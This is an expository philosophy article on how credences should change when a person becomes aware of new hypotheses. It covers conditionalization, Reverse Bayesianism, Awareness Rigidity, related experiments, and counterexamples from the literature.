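# Permissivism about credences after awareness growth

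## Credences, coherence and the arrival of a new hypothesis

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. Some of its norms govern how a person's degrees of belief should fit together at one time, and others govern how they should change when she gets new evidence. The norms for change assume that she already had the relevant possibilities in mind, but often she did not. Physicists in the middle of the nineteenth century, for example, had no degree of belief in special relativity, high or low, because nobody had thought of it. Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to entertain such a proposition. They disagree about whether anything beyond the probability axioms governs what a person should believe immediately afterwards. Permissivists about awareness growth hold that more than one response can be rational.

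### Credences and the two standard norms

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (no confidence at all) and 1 (certainty). *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) uses an example to show why credences should fit together. Suppose you believe more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. These credences don't fit together, because six is an even number.

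Probabilism, or coherence, is the norm that rules this out. A coherent person gives credence 1 to every tautology and 0 to every contradiction. When two propositions cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other holds is the sum of her credences in each. It follows that she is never more confident of a claim than of something it entails. She must also be certain of every logical truth, however long the proof, but coherence otherwise requires little of her. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a thesis on awareness growth, points out that someone who is certain for no reason that an ordinary coin will land heads is perfectly coherent. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, admitted that the theory "does not censure the neighbor whom we find superstitious or paranoid".

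Coherence applies only to propositions a person has credences in. Her agenda is the set of those propositions at a given time, and real people's agendas are small.

The norm for change is conditionalization, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has an example that will be useful throughout. In Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, you have a friend, Jan, and you sort people's politics into liberal, centrist and conservative. Your credences are 3/12 that Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. Then you learn for certain that she is not a conservative. Conditionalization tells you to take your old credence in each proposition together with the evidence, and divide by your old credence in the evidence:

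c′(X) = c(X & E) / c(E), provided c(E) is above 0.

Here c is your old credence function, which assigns a number to each item on your agenda, c′ is your new one, and E is what you learned, that Jan is not a conservative. Your old credence in E was 5/12, so your new credence that she is a liberal is 3/12 divided by 5/12, which is 3/5. Your new credence that she is a centrist is 2/5, and your new credence that she is a conservative is 0.

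In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson break the rule into two parts. Certainty requires you to give credence 1 to what you have learned, and rigidity requires your credences conditional on what you have learned to stay as they were. In Jan's case, you already thought that, if she was not a conservative, she was more likely to be a liberal than a centrist by 3 to 2, and rigidity preserves that ratio.

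The rule determines your new credences given your initial ones, but it doesn't constrain the initial ones. Someone who started with credences of 1/12, 4/12 and 7/12 and learned the same thing would end at 1/5 liberal and 4/5 centrist without violating either norm.

### A concept without evidence

Suppose you acquire the concept of a leftist but learn nothing more about Jan. You can now form the proposition that Jan is a leftist, but you don't yet have a credence in it. What credence should you adopt, and how, if at all, should your other three credences change?

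Conditionalization gives no answer, for two reasons. First, it requires that you have learned some proposition E, and you have learned none, except perhaps a tautology. Conditioning on a tautology leaves your old credences unchanged. Second, it requires an old credence in X, and you had none in "Jan is a leftist" because that proposition was not on your agenda, which is different from its being on your agenda with a low credence.

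If you keep your credences in the old propositions, you stay certain that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Coherence then forces your credence in the new hypothesis to 0, as Romanovskiy shows, and it stays there. Your credence in "X and E" can never exceed your credence in X, so if your credence in X is 0, the formula returns 0 whatever the evidence.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2016) describes a case that shows the harm in giving a new hypothesis a credence of 0. A food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five strips come up positive, which favours the careless kitchen over the careful one by more than three million to one. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in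 which case every test would come up positive. Had she given that hypothesis a credence of one in a thousand before testing, and split the rest evenly between the other two, the five positives would have raised it to about 86% (my calculation, using her infection rates). If she introduces it at 0, it stays at 0, and she shuts the restaurant down because of contaminated strips. The starting credence of a new hypothesis can therefore make a large difference, and the standard rule for updating credences does not supply it.

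### Refinement and expansion

Awareness can grow in two ways, and the leftist version of Jan's case is an example of only one of them, expansion. In an expansion, you add a possibility outside all those you had considered. Here, you had thought that liberal, centrist and conservative were the only possibilities, and you add leftist.

In a refinement, you split a possibility you already had. Suppose you start by considering only whether Jan is on the left (credence 4/5) or on the right (1/5). You then discover that politics has a social axis as well as an economic one. Your two possibilities become four: left-libertarian, left-authoritarian, right-libertarian and right-authoritarian. Each of these falls within one of the original two.

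Refinement and expansion can happen together. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a person wondering about tonight's film considers whether it will be French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. She might realise that the difficulty of the language varies (refinement), that the film could be a drama (expansion), or both at once. A refinement can also split some of the old possibilities and leave others whole.

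How sharp the line is between expansion and refinement depends on which propositions you considered to begin with. Some Bayesians recommend always including a catch-all, the proposition that none of the hypotheses formulated so far is true. If you had kept a catch-all for Jan, "leftist" would have been part of it, and the expansion would have been a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can have a well-defined catch-all, and they treat awareness growth as the replacement of one space of possibilities by another. De Canson (2024) argues instead, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, that orthodox Bayesianism can handle awareness growth because such growth consists in getting better at telling possibilities apart. If she is right, expansion is not a separate kind of awareness growth. The distinction still matters here, because a person without a catch-all, unlike one who merely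 refines, has already given all her credence to other hypotheses when the new one arrives.

### What coherence alone requires

In the "leftist" example, suppose that coherence is the only norm in force. You take the four categories to exclude one another and, now, to exhaust the possibilities. Coherence then requires only that your four new credences each be at least 0 and sum to 1. If x is your credence that Jan is a leftist, x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the other three can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1 − x.

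All of the following are coherent, starting from 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12:

| What you do | Leftist | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the new hypothesis nothing | 0 | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 |
| Take a quarter, in proportion, from the old three | 4/16 | 3/16 | 2/16 | 7/16 |
| Take it all from liberal | 2/12 | 1/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 |
| Divide evenly | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Reshuffle the old three only | 0 | 7/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 |
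| Become certain of the new hypothesis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth row is the strange one, because you become much more confident that Jan is a liberal, on no evidence, merely by learning a concept that you then decide does not apply to her. Most people would call that irrational, and perhaps it is, but it is not incoherent, because coherence concerns only how the credences you hold at one time relate to each other.

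Coherence links your old and new credences only through arithmetic. Your three old credences added up to 1, so if your credence x in the new hypothesis is above 0, at least one of them has to fall. Coherence doesn't determine which one, or by how much. It doesn't even require x to be above 0. That requires a further principle, such as Cromwell's rule, which reserves credences of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths.

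The axioms leave you just as free after refinement. Your credence that Jan is on the left must now equal the sum of your credences in left-libertarian and left-authoritarian, but they don't require that sum to equal the 4/5 you had before. You could give each of the four possibilities 1/4, which would lower your credence in "left" to 1/2.

If four credences must sum to 1, you can choose three of them freely. In the leftist case, Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that ratios between old credences stay fixed when awareness grows, would settle two of those choices and leave you to choose only x. A rule that also fixed x would settle all four credences.

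### Three questions under one name

Someone who says that "permissivism is true of awareness growth" might be answering any of these:

- How much credence should the new hypothesis get? A permissivist on this point thinks that several values of x are rational, perhaps all of them.
- May the ratios among the old hypotheses change? Before you had the concept of a leftist, you thought liberal more likely than centrist by 3 to 2. The question is whether you may come out of the experience thinking them equally likely.
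- May you abandon the old credences altogether, and set new ones as though for the first time? Paul Teller raised this in 1975, in a passage that Romanovskiy quotes. As far as Teller knew, nobody in the subjective Bayesian tradition had tried to say when a person should go on conditionalizing and when she should start from scratch.

You could allow any value of x while requiring that the ratios be preserved. The second row of the table would then be fine, as would any other row built the same way with a different x. You could also hold that anyone who still stands by her old credences must preserve their ratios, but that nothing obliges her to go on standing by them. This position is strict in its first claim and permissive in its second, which is easy to miss if the question is simply whether old credences constrain new ones.

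In an older use, from the wider debate, permissivism is the view that more than one credence function can be a rational response to the same evidence. Uniqueness denies this and holds that evidence fixes one rational credence function. Meacham (2014), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, emphasizes the phrase "all and only", since on the Uniqueness view one's evidence settles one's state of belief and nothing else plays any part.

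As Pettigrew observes, defenders of Uniqueness can easily handle awareness growth, because they never needed a norm linking earlier credences to later ones. They adopt whatever credences their current evidence supports. On one version, these are the credences with maximum entropy, roughly the least opinionated ones compatible with the evidence. If you have no evidence about Jan, that means 1/3 each while you have three categories and 1/4 each once you have four, whatever your earlier credences were. Uniqueness has other problems, chiefly that of saying which credence function the evidence picks out, but they are not specific to awareness growth.

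For a permissivist, the evidence does not single out one set of credences. Your earlier credences could narrow the options, but conditionalization, the standard rule for updating them, does not cover the arrival of a new hypothesis. That is why Pettigrew thinks the problem only really arises for permissivists. Some permissivists can avoid it, however. Time-slice epistemologists hold that no norm of rationality links a person's credences at different times, so those who are also permissivists can accept every row of the table that is reasonable in its own right. Romanovskiy objects that they also lose conditionalization. The problem is harder for the common view that many starting points are rational but evidence should still change your credences in a regular way. Anyone who holds this view already believes that old credences can constrain new ones, at least when evidence arrives, and needs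 to explain whether they still do so when a new hypothesis arrives.

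## The rules that keep old credences or their ratios

When you acquire the concept of a leftist, you learn nothing about Jan, so it seems natural that your opinions about her should change no more than they have to. Economists and philosophers have turned this thought into several rules. The rules nearly coincide when awareness grows by refinement, but when it grows by expansion, they differ mainly in whether the new hypothesis may receive any credence.

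### Stating the rules

The best known is Reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed as part of a theory of choice. Let c be your old credence function and c′ your new one. For any two of your old possibilities X and Y, each with old credence above 0, the rule requires that

c′(X) / c′(Y) = c(X) / c(Y).

Suppose you give "Jan is a leftist" a credence of m. The other three hypotheses must then share 1 − m, and they must share it in the old proportions of 3 to 2 to 7. Each old credence is therefore multiplied by (1 − m):

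| Leftist (m) | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 |
| 1/13 | 3/13 | 2/13 | 7/13 |
| 1/2 | 3/24 | 2/24 | 7/24 |
| 9/10 | 3/120 | 2/120 | 7/120 |

Reverse Bayesianism permits every row and excludes only m = 1, where the ratios would be 0/0. So it is partly permissive, and it would not help the food inspector choose between credences of one in a thousand and one in two for contaminated strips.

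The name makes sense if you run the change backwards. If you start from any row of the table and conditionalize on Jan not being a leftist, you get 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 again.

The rule can't apply to every pair of propositions on your agenda. Before you thought of leftists, your credences in "conservative" and "not a conservative" were in the ratio 7 to 5. Preserving that ratio would fix "conservative" at 7/12, because the two credences must add up to 1. But if m is 1/4, "conservative" falls to 7/16 and "not a conservative" rises to 9/16, since it now includes "leftist". Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to pairs of incompatible basic propositions, meaning those that contain no "not", "and" or "or".

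Richard Bradley reaches a similar rule in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains it with Bradley's weather example. Suppose your credence that tomorrow will be cold and cloudy is 0.2. If it then occurs to you that the weather can be humid or not, your credence in "cold and cloudy" should still be 0.2, now split between the humid and dry versions. If it occurs to you instead that tomorrow might be misty, a possibility you had left out, your old credences may fall, but their ratios must stay the same. Pettigrew calls Bradley's rule Rigid Extension. Wenmackers and Romeijn adopt a similar constraint for sets of rival scientific theories, requiring the new credence function to respect the old one on the part of the agenda that both cover.

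Steele and Stefánsson formulate a general principle that they think these authors have in mind, and they call it Awareness Rigidity. Let O be the proposition that one of your old possibilities is true. Then for every X on your old agenda,

c′(X | O) = c(X).

Your new credences, conditional on the proposition O that the truth lies among the possibilities you used to consider, should equal your old credences. In Jan's case, O is "liberal, centrist or conservative". Identifying O takes more care when possibilities have several dimensions. In the film example, you were once certain of both "French or German" and "thriller or comedy". Once you think of dramas, "French or German" still covers every possibility, but "thriller or comedy" covers only the old ones, so O is "thriller or comedy".

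Conservatism is the strongest rule. It requires c′(X) = c(X) for every X on your old agenda, with no supposition attached.

### Which rules entail which

In a refinement, O covers the whole of the new space, so you are certain of it, and conditioning on it makes no difference. Awareness Rigidity then requires exactly what Conservatism requires. Reverse Bayesianism, applied to the full list of old possibilities, gives the same result. Your credences that Jan is on the left and on the right were 4/5 and 1/5. Their ratio must stay 4 to 1, and they must still add up to 1, so neither can change. You may divide the 4/5 between left-libertarian and left-authoritarian however you like, and the 1/5 between right-libertarian and right-authoritarian, so you keep two of your three free choices. But you may not give each of the four possibilities 1/4.

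In an expansion, if your new credence in leftist is m, your new credence in O is 1 − m. Awareness Rigidity requires c′(X) divided by 1 − m to equal c(X), so each old credence is multiplied by 1 − m, as in the table. This keeps the ratios between old credences the same, as Reverse Bayesianism requires. Reverse Bayesianism also entails Awareness Rigidity, provided that every old possibility had positive credence. Conservatism entails both rules, but neither entails Conservatism, because only Conservatism requires m to be 0, which was the mistake that led the restaurant to close.

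A catch-all category would make Conservatism less restrictive. If you had started with 3/15, 2/15 and 7/15 in the three familiar categories and 3/15 in "something else", you could give 1/15 out of that last 3/15 to "leftist" and keep all your old credences. But m could then never exceed 3/15, and you would have had to set that limit before you knew which new categories it might have to cover.

These entailments hold when Reverse Bayesianism applies to whole possibilities. If it applies only to basic propositions, you can violate it while satisfying Awareness Rigidity. Suppose the only genres you know of are thrillers and comedies, and in each you think tonight's film is twice as likely to be German as French. Then you become aware of dramas, give them credence 1/4, and assume that any drama would be French. Among thrillers and comedies, German is still twice as likely as French, as Awareness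 Rigidity requires. But overall, German and French now have credence 1/2 each, so the ratio between two basic propositions has changed.

The converse also fails, even in a refinement. Suppose you have credence 1/4 in each of French thriller, French comedy, German thriller and German comedy. After thinking about language difficulty, you become certain that the film is either a French thriller or a German comedy, with credence 1/2 in each. French and German are still equally likely, and so are thriller and comedy, so the basic ratios are unchanged. But your credence in "French thriller" has doubled, which violates Awareness Rigidity.

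### Why ratios?

The informal motive for these rules is the same as for conditionalization. Steele and Stefánsson state it as the maxim that you should hold fixed any credences that the learning experience does not directly affect. For example, discovering that a film's language can be hard or easy seems to have no bearing on whether the film is French. Bradley similarly argues that finding your old categories too coarse gives you no reason to change your mind about those categories.

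The maxim needs supplementing for expansion, because there is more than one way to make room for the new hypothesis while disturbing the old credences as little as possible. Suppose you give "leftist" 3/12 and take 1/12 from each of the others, which leaves 2/12 for liberal, 1/12 for centrist and 6/12 for conservative. This preserves the differences between your old credences instead of their ratios, and it seems to be just as conservative a change.

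Bradley answers that a conservative change should preserve your relational beliefs, which your conditional credences express. A further argument supports him. Suppose you think of the leftist hypothesis and then learn that it is false. If you had subtracted equal amounts from your old credences, conditionalizing would leave you at 2/9, 1/9 and 6/9, so you would have changed your opinion of Jan's politics by thinking of a hypothesis and then dismissing it. If you had scaled your credences in proportion, conditionalizing would restore your original credences.

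This is a good reason to prefer ratios to differences, as long as you learned nothing about how the old hypotheses compare by thinking of the new one. Steele and Stefánsson deny that this condition always holds, and they doubt that there is a general way to separate the credences that awareness growth affects from those it doesn't. The next section covers their cases.

### Deriving the rule from preferences

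Karni and Vierø's approach is more formal than the maxim. Like other economists who infer a person's beliefs from her choices, they make assumptions about preferences and derive from them that the ratios of old credences stay the same.

They define each possible state by the consequence that each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. If you discover a third consequence, there are nine, and the five new ones lie outside the original four. This is an expansion. One of their examples is Columbus's voyage, since he could not have included a new continent among its possible outcomes. If you discover a third act instead, each of the original four states splits in two, making eight. This is a refinement. The invention of option trading is an example, since options gave people new ways of reaching familiar gains and losses.

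They assume that at each level of awareness, a person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. By a theorem of Anscombe and Aumann, her preferences then fit exactly one probability function. An axiom called awareness consistency connects the levels. Suppose two acts defined on the old states are extended to the new states so that both acts have the same result in each new state. The axiom requires her to rank the extended acts as she ranked the originals.

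Here is how it works for Jan. Imagine two tickets, with prizes in units of utility so that attitudes to risk don't matter. One pays 2 if Jan is a liberal. The other pays 3 if she is a centrist. At your old credences each is worth 1/2, because 2 × 3/12 = 3 × 2/12, so you are indifferent between them. Now you think of leftists, and both tickets acquire a clause that pays 10 if Jan is a leftist. Awareness consistency requires you to remain indifferent:

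2 × c′(liberal) + 10m = 3 × c′(centrist) + 10m.

The 10m cancels, leaving a ratio of 3 to 2. The proof generalizes this step: whatever the two acts have in common on the new states cancels, so your ranking depends only on your new credences in the old states. That ranking must match the old one for every pair of acts. Since only one probability function can fit a set of preferences, your new credences in the old states, divided by their total, must equal your old credences. For refinements, Karni and Vierø use a parallel axiom, projection consistency, which applies to bets on an old state and on the set of finer states that replaces it.

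Because m cancels in every such comparison, the axiom can't determine it. Determining m would require tickets that pay differently if Jan is a leftist, and awareness consistency doesn't cover those. Karni and Vierø accept this but deny that it is a special weakness. Savage's theory doesn't determine a person's prior either. We infer the prior from her preferences, and Karni and Vierø would infer m from your preferences in the same way once you can bet on leftists. The comparison is fair, so their rule leaves m as open as subjective Bayesianism leaves the choice of a prior.

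The axiom may only restate the rule rather than justify it. Karni and Vierø also assumed that a person's attitudes to risk stay the same as her awareness grows, but Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in a later paper also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, note that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid have since shown this assumption to be redundant. Awareness consistency is therefore the only axiom needed to connect old and new credences. Given expected utility theory at each level of awareness, it is equivalent to preserving the ratios, so someone who doubts the rule has as much reason to doubt the axiom.

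Karni and Vierø say that their axiom resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, on which a preference between two acts should not depend on the states where they agree. But consider someone whose credences change from 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 to 1/4 in each of the four categories. She now prefers the ticket on "centrist", which is worth 3/4 to her before we count the leftist clause, against 2/4 for the other. Both before and after the change, her preferences are coherent and she ignores the states where the tickets agree, as Savage requires. She violates only the requirement that her later preferences match her earlier ones, and the sure-thing principle doesn't support that requirement, because it concerns preferences held at one time. The derivation shows that anyone who accepts fixed conditional preferences is committed to fixed ratios. It doesn't show that anyone should accept either, which is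 why the arguments from accuracy and from sure loss in later sections matter.

### Extending the rule

Karni and Vierø also apply the ratio rule to possibilities that a person had conceived of and ruled out. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. Once people understood the connection, a state with credence 0 needed a positive credence, and conditionalization can't raise a credence from 0. Karni and Vierø's rule lowers the credences of the other states proportionally to make room for the newly possible ones, as in an expansion.

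Discoveries can also eliminate old possibilities. Karni and colleagues describe an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure he won't compete next month without it, and he thinks his chances are 50-50 with it. Then he learns that the drug is addictive. Taking it would certainly keep him out next month and might end his career, a consequence he had never considered. The discovery eliminates one of his two old possibilities and adds a new one. Karni and colleagues weaken the axiom so that only the surviving states must keep their ratios. Only one old state survives in the athlete's case, so there is no ratio to keep, and the rule doesn't constrain how he divides his credence between that state and the new one.

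This weaker rule permits more than it seems to. Suppose that thinking of leftists leads you to lower your credence in "liberal" from 3/12 to 1/12 and to keep your other old credences the same. The original rule forbids this. The weaker rule allows it if we divide "liberal" into three possibilities of 1/12 each and you conclude that two of them were never really possible, because the remaining possibilities keep their ratios. Karni and colleagues don't say which states a discovery should eliminate. They regard that as subjective, and point out that some people took modern genetics to refute Lamarck while others did not. If you may eliminate possibilities this freely, fixed ratios among those that remain will not restrict your broader opinions very much.

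Others have made the rule more demanding by fixing m. Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022) connects Reverse Bayesianism with the statistical problem of estimating the chance that the next specimen will belong to an unknown species. The oldest explicit answer is probably Augustus De Morgan's, from 1838. If you have met three liberals, two centrists and seven conservatives, De Morgan's rule gives the next person a 3/13 chance of being a liberal, 2/13 of being a centrist, 7/13 of being a conservative and 1/13 of being a kind you have never met. If she turns out to be a leftist, the chances for the person after her are 3/14, 2/14 and 7/14 for the old kinds, 1/14 for leftist and 1/14 for a kind still unseen. The rule keeps the ratios among the old kinds and determines every new credence.

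De Morgan's rule can do this because it reserves credence for the unknown from the start and because you have met a leftist. Neither is true in Jan's case, where you have only acquired a concept. Not all such prediction rules preserve ratios, either. De Morgan's rule and its best-known successors assume that the order of observations is irrelevant, and Schipper shows that this symmetry assumption does not by itself guarantee Reverse Bayesianism.

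### Do people keep their ratios?

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) tested in the laboratory whether people follow the rule. In the first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn in which 24 balls carried a prize of 80 tokens and 36 a prize of 190, then estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters brought out a second urn, revealed that it contained a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied it into the first. Participants then estimated again. Only some of them had heard in advance that new prizes might appear.

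On average, the estimates for the two old prizes fell by 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points, and the ratio between them stayed about the same. Becker and colleagues detected a shift in the ratio in only one of their four groups, and it was small. Most individuals did change the ratio, though usually only a little. Across the four groups, 68 of 343 people kept it exactly, 153 raised it and 122 lowered it.

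This is weaker support than it sounds, even for the claim that people in fact reason this way. The experimenters made clear that the second urn held no 80s or 190s, so the true ratio could not have changed, and anyone who paid attention had a reason to keep it unrelated to awareness growth. A prize of 375 tokens is also hardly a new concept. Becker (2024) also worries, in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, that the data cannot distinguish a person who follows Reverse Bayesianism from one who hasn't reconsidered the old ratio at all.

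The follow-up allowed the composition of the urns to change. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the study, reports that people don't systematically depart from the old ratios when the new situation contains parts of the old one, but eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one when the whole regime might have changed.

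## Counterexamples to the ratio rule and the replies

The ratio rule looks right for Jan because acquiring the concept of a leftist seems not to affect the relative probabilities of liberal, centrist and conservative. Sometimes a new concept does affect the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses. In other cases, the old ratio only reflected how many hypotheses you had thought of.

### When the old list was too short

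In an example from Mahtani, you are staying with your friend Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You consider only the landlord and Bob, and give each a credence of 1/2. You know that Bob is a tenant, so you also have credence 1/2 that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

Before you became aware of the other tenant, your credence that the singer was Bob equalled your credence that the singer was a tenant. If the ratio rule applies to both propositions, the two credences have to stay equal. But the singer is a tenant if it is Bob or the other tenant, so the credences can stay equal only if you give credence 0 to the new possibility that the other tenant is singing.

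Applying the rule only to incompatible propositions doesn't help. "Landlord" and "tenant" are incompatible, had credence 1/2 each, and still cover every possibility, so both must stay at 1/2. "Landlord" and "Bob" are also incompatible and had equal credences, so "Bob" must get 1/2 too, which leaves nothing for the other tenant.

In 2019, Steele and Stefánsson proposed a narrower restriction, which Mahtani tests on this case. It fixes the ratio between two old propositions only when the new proposition is irrelevant to how they compare, meaning that it rules out both of them or that supposing it true leaves their ratio unchanged. The other tenant's singing would rule out both the landlord and Bob as the singer, so your credences in those two must stay equal. It would rule out Bob but not "a tenant", so the ratio between Bob and "a tenant" may change. You could then give 1/3 to each of the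 three people, which seems reasonable.

Mahtani's second case defeats this repair. You know that a ten-pence coin is fair, and you think that the tails side always shows a lion. So you have credence 1/2 in each of heads, tails, and the coin landing lion side up. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. The logical relations are the same as before, with heads in place of the landlord, the lion in place of Bob, and tails in place of "a tenant". The restricted rule therefore keeps heads and lion equal. If you give Stonehenge 1/10, heads and lion must get 9/20 each, which raises your credence in tails to 11/20 even though you know that the coin is fair. You should instead keep heads and tails at 1/2 and take the whole 1/10 from the lion.

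Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could get both cases right, because they have the same form but need different treatment. I think the cases differ in the reasons for the credences, which a credence function doesn't include. You gave the landlord 1/2 because you could think of two candidates. You gave heads 1/2 because you knew that the coin was fair, and a new picture on the other side doesn't change that.

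In a case from Pettigrew, you set your credences by counting the possible political views. You know nothing about how common the views are, so you give 1/3 each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still know nothing about how common any of the four views is, so you give each 1/4. Your credence that Jan is some kind of liberal has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, and your credence that she is a conservative has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4. You reason that you would have had these credences if you had known of all four views from the start.

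One could object that "ordoliberal" is a subcategory, and that you should divide your credence among the main categories first, as a zoologist might consider genera before species. Pettigrew replies that getting your position accepted as a main category can be a shrewd political move, so the level of a category is no evidence of how many people belong to it.

A more general worry is that dividing credence evenly makes your opinion of Jan depend on your vocabulary. If you next discover that conservatives come in three kinds, your credence in "liberal" drops from 1/2 to 2/6. This is a real problem, but it counts against the original 1/3s as much as against the later 1/4s. Pettigrew only needs an even division to be one reasonable policy, and someone who kept "liberal" at 1/3 and gave 1/6 to each kind of liberal would also seem reasonable. So his case shows that you are permitted to break the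 old ratios, whereas the coin case supports the stronger claim that you are sometimes required to.

### When the new hypothesis is evidence

Steele and Stefánsson use a different kind of case, in which the new proposition is relevant to the old ones.

Their first example is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Becoming aware of Einstein's theory and then accepting it made them more confident that the speed doesn't depend on this.

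In their second example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. Suppose your credences were 9/10 in an affair and 1/10 in ordinary friendship. You now give the party 1/2, and you are sure that if they are planning a party, they are only friends. On the supposition that they aren't, you keep your old credences. Your credence in an affair is then 9/20 and your credence in friendship is 11/20, so the ratio of the two has changed from 9:1 to 9:11.

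The third example returns to tonight's film. You realise that the difficulty of the language varies. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you had given 1/2 each to thriller and comedy. You now have credence 4/5 that the language is easy, and you think that an easy film has a 3/4 chance of being a thriller and a difficult one a 1/4 chance. Your credence in "thriller" becomes

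4/5 × 3/4 + 1/5 × 1/4 = 13/20.

Some of these examples are stronger than others, because the ratio rule is supposed to apply only when you gain no evidence. Hill (2013), in *Awareness and equilibrium*, distinguishes pure changes of awareness, where you only start to consider an issue, from compound ones, where you also learn something about it. Starting to wonder whether there is a hole in the ozone layer is a pure change, and finding out that there is one is compound. The relativity example looks compound, since the physicists came to accept the theory as well as to understand it. The party example is closer to pure, although your friend's suggestion might tell you that she finds a party plausible. The film example is the strongest, because the thought simply occurs to you.

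A defender of the rule might say that you were just careless about the film, since you already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you hadn't considered that a film's language could make it difficult. You had most of what you needed for the inference, and the new concept supplied the rest.

Romanovskiy discusses a similar example about a quiz show. Jill must say in which period Offa of Mercia ruled, given that it was between the years 1 and 2000. She knows nothing about Offa, so she sets her credences in proportion to the length of each period: 750 years for Antiquity, 650 for the Middle Ages, 400 for the Early Modern Period and 200 for the Modern Period. A friend happens to mention the early, high and late Middle Ages, which makes Jill think that the Middle Ages began earlier than she had supposed, perhaps in 500. The lengths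 become 500, 900, 400 and 200 years, and the ratio of her credence in "Middle Ages" to her credence in "Modern Period" rises from 3.25 to 4.5. Again one could object that Jill is only correcting a mistake, but Romanovskiy replies that she couldn't have recognised the mistake without the new distinction.

His second quiz question is less convincing. Jill gives credence 1/4 to each of four centuries in which the Treaty of Rapallo might have been signed, then favours the twentieth after her friend mentions that the League of Nations was founded in 1920. She has learned a fact, so a defender of the ratio rule can treat her change in credence as a response to ordinary evidence.

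Some of the cases don't threaten Awareness Rigidity, the principle that your new credences, on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true, should match your old ones. The table applies this principle to the figures above, with 1/10 for Stonehenge.

| Case | Ratio that changes | Awareness Rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | landlord to tenant, 1:1 to 1:2 | satisfied |
| Surprise party | affair to friendship, 9:1 to 9:11 | satisfied |
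| Coin | heads to lion, 1:1 to 5:4 | violated |
| Ordoliberals | liberal to conservative, 1:1 to 2:1 | violated |
| Film | thriller to comedy, 1:1 to 13:7 | violated |

In the party case, for example, you kept your old view of what was going on if there was no party. The film example violates Awareness Rigidity because it is a refinement, where the principle requires the same as Conservatism. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject Awareness Rigidity for refinements, but leave open whether anyone could rationally violate it in an expansion. The coin example may settle that question, because adding Stonehenge gives you a new possibility without making any old one more detailed, which is how they define expansion.

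### Have the old propositions changed?

One defence of the rule is that the old sentences now express different propositions. "A tenant is singing" covered only Bob until you thought of another tenant, and now it covers both. If these are two propositions, the rule does not require you to have the same credence in each. Similarly, a defender could say that "the measured speed of light is constant" expresses a new proposition once it includes the version that relativity predicts.

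Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. To represent how things look to the physicist, it is natural to say that she has changed her mind about a single hypothesis. Mahtani adds that if every growth in awareness produced a new set of propositions, there would be no credences to compare before and after, so the rule would have no content.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, makes the idea more rigorous by dividing awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, you work out which of your new propositions correspond to which old ones. In the second, belief extension, you assign credences, and the ratio rule applies only at this stage. Roussos holds that the reformulated rule can handle cases like Mahtani's.

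Romanovskiy uses embeddings, borrowed from earlier work by Roussos, to show how this could go. An embedding is a function that assigns a different new proposition to each old one and preserves "and" and "or". It doesn't have to preserve "not", because "not a conservative" may come to include leftists. Before you thought of another tenant, "Bob" and "a tenant" picked out the same possibility, so we can treat them as one old proposition and choose which new proposition should stand for it. In the shower case, it should be "Bob", and the rule correctly keeps Bob and the landlord equally likely. In the coin case, it should be "tails", and the rule correctly keeps heads and tails equally likely.

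The difficulty is choosing the correspondence. Roussos proposes choosing it conservatively, preserving whatever earlier reasoning about your possibilities the discovery doesn't affect. That seems to favour "tails" for the coin, since Stonehenge doesn't affect your reasons for thinking that heads and tails are equally likely. But these reasons aren't part of your credence function, so the ratio rule now depends on information it was supposed not to need.

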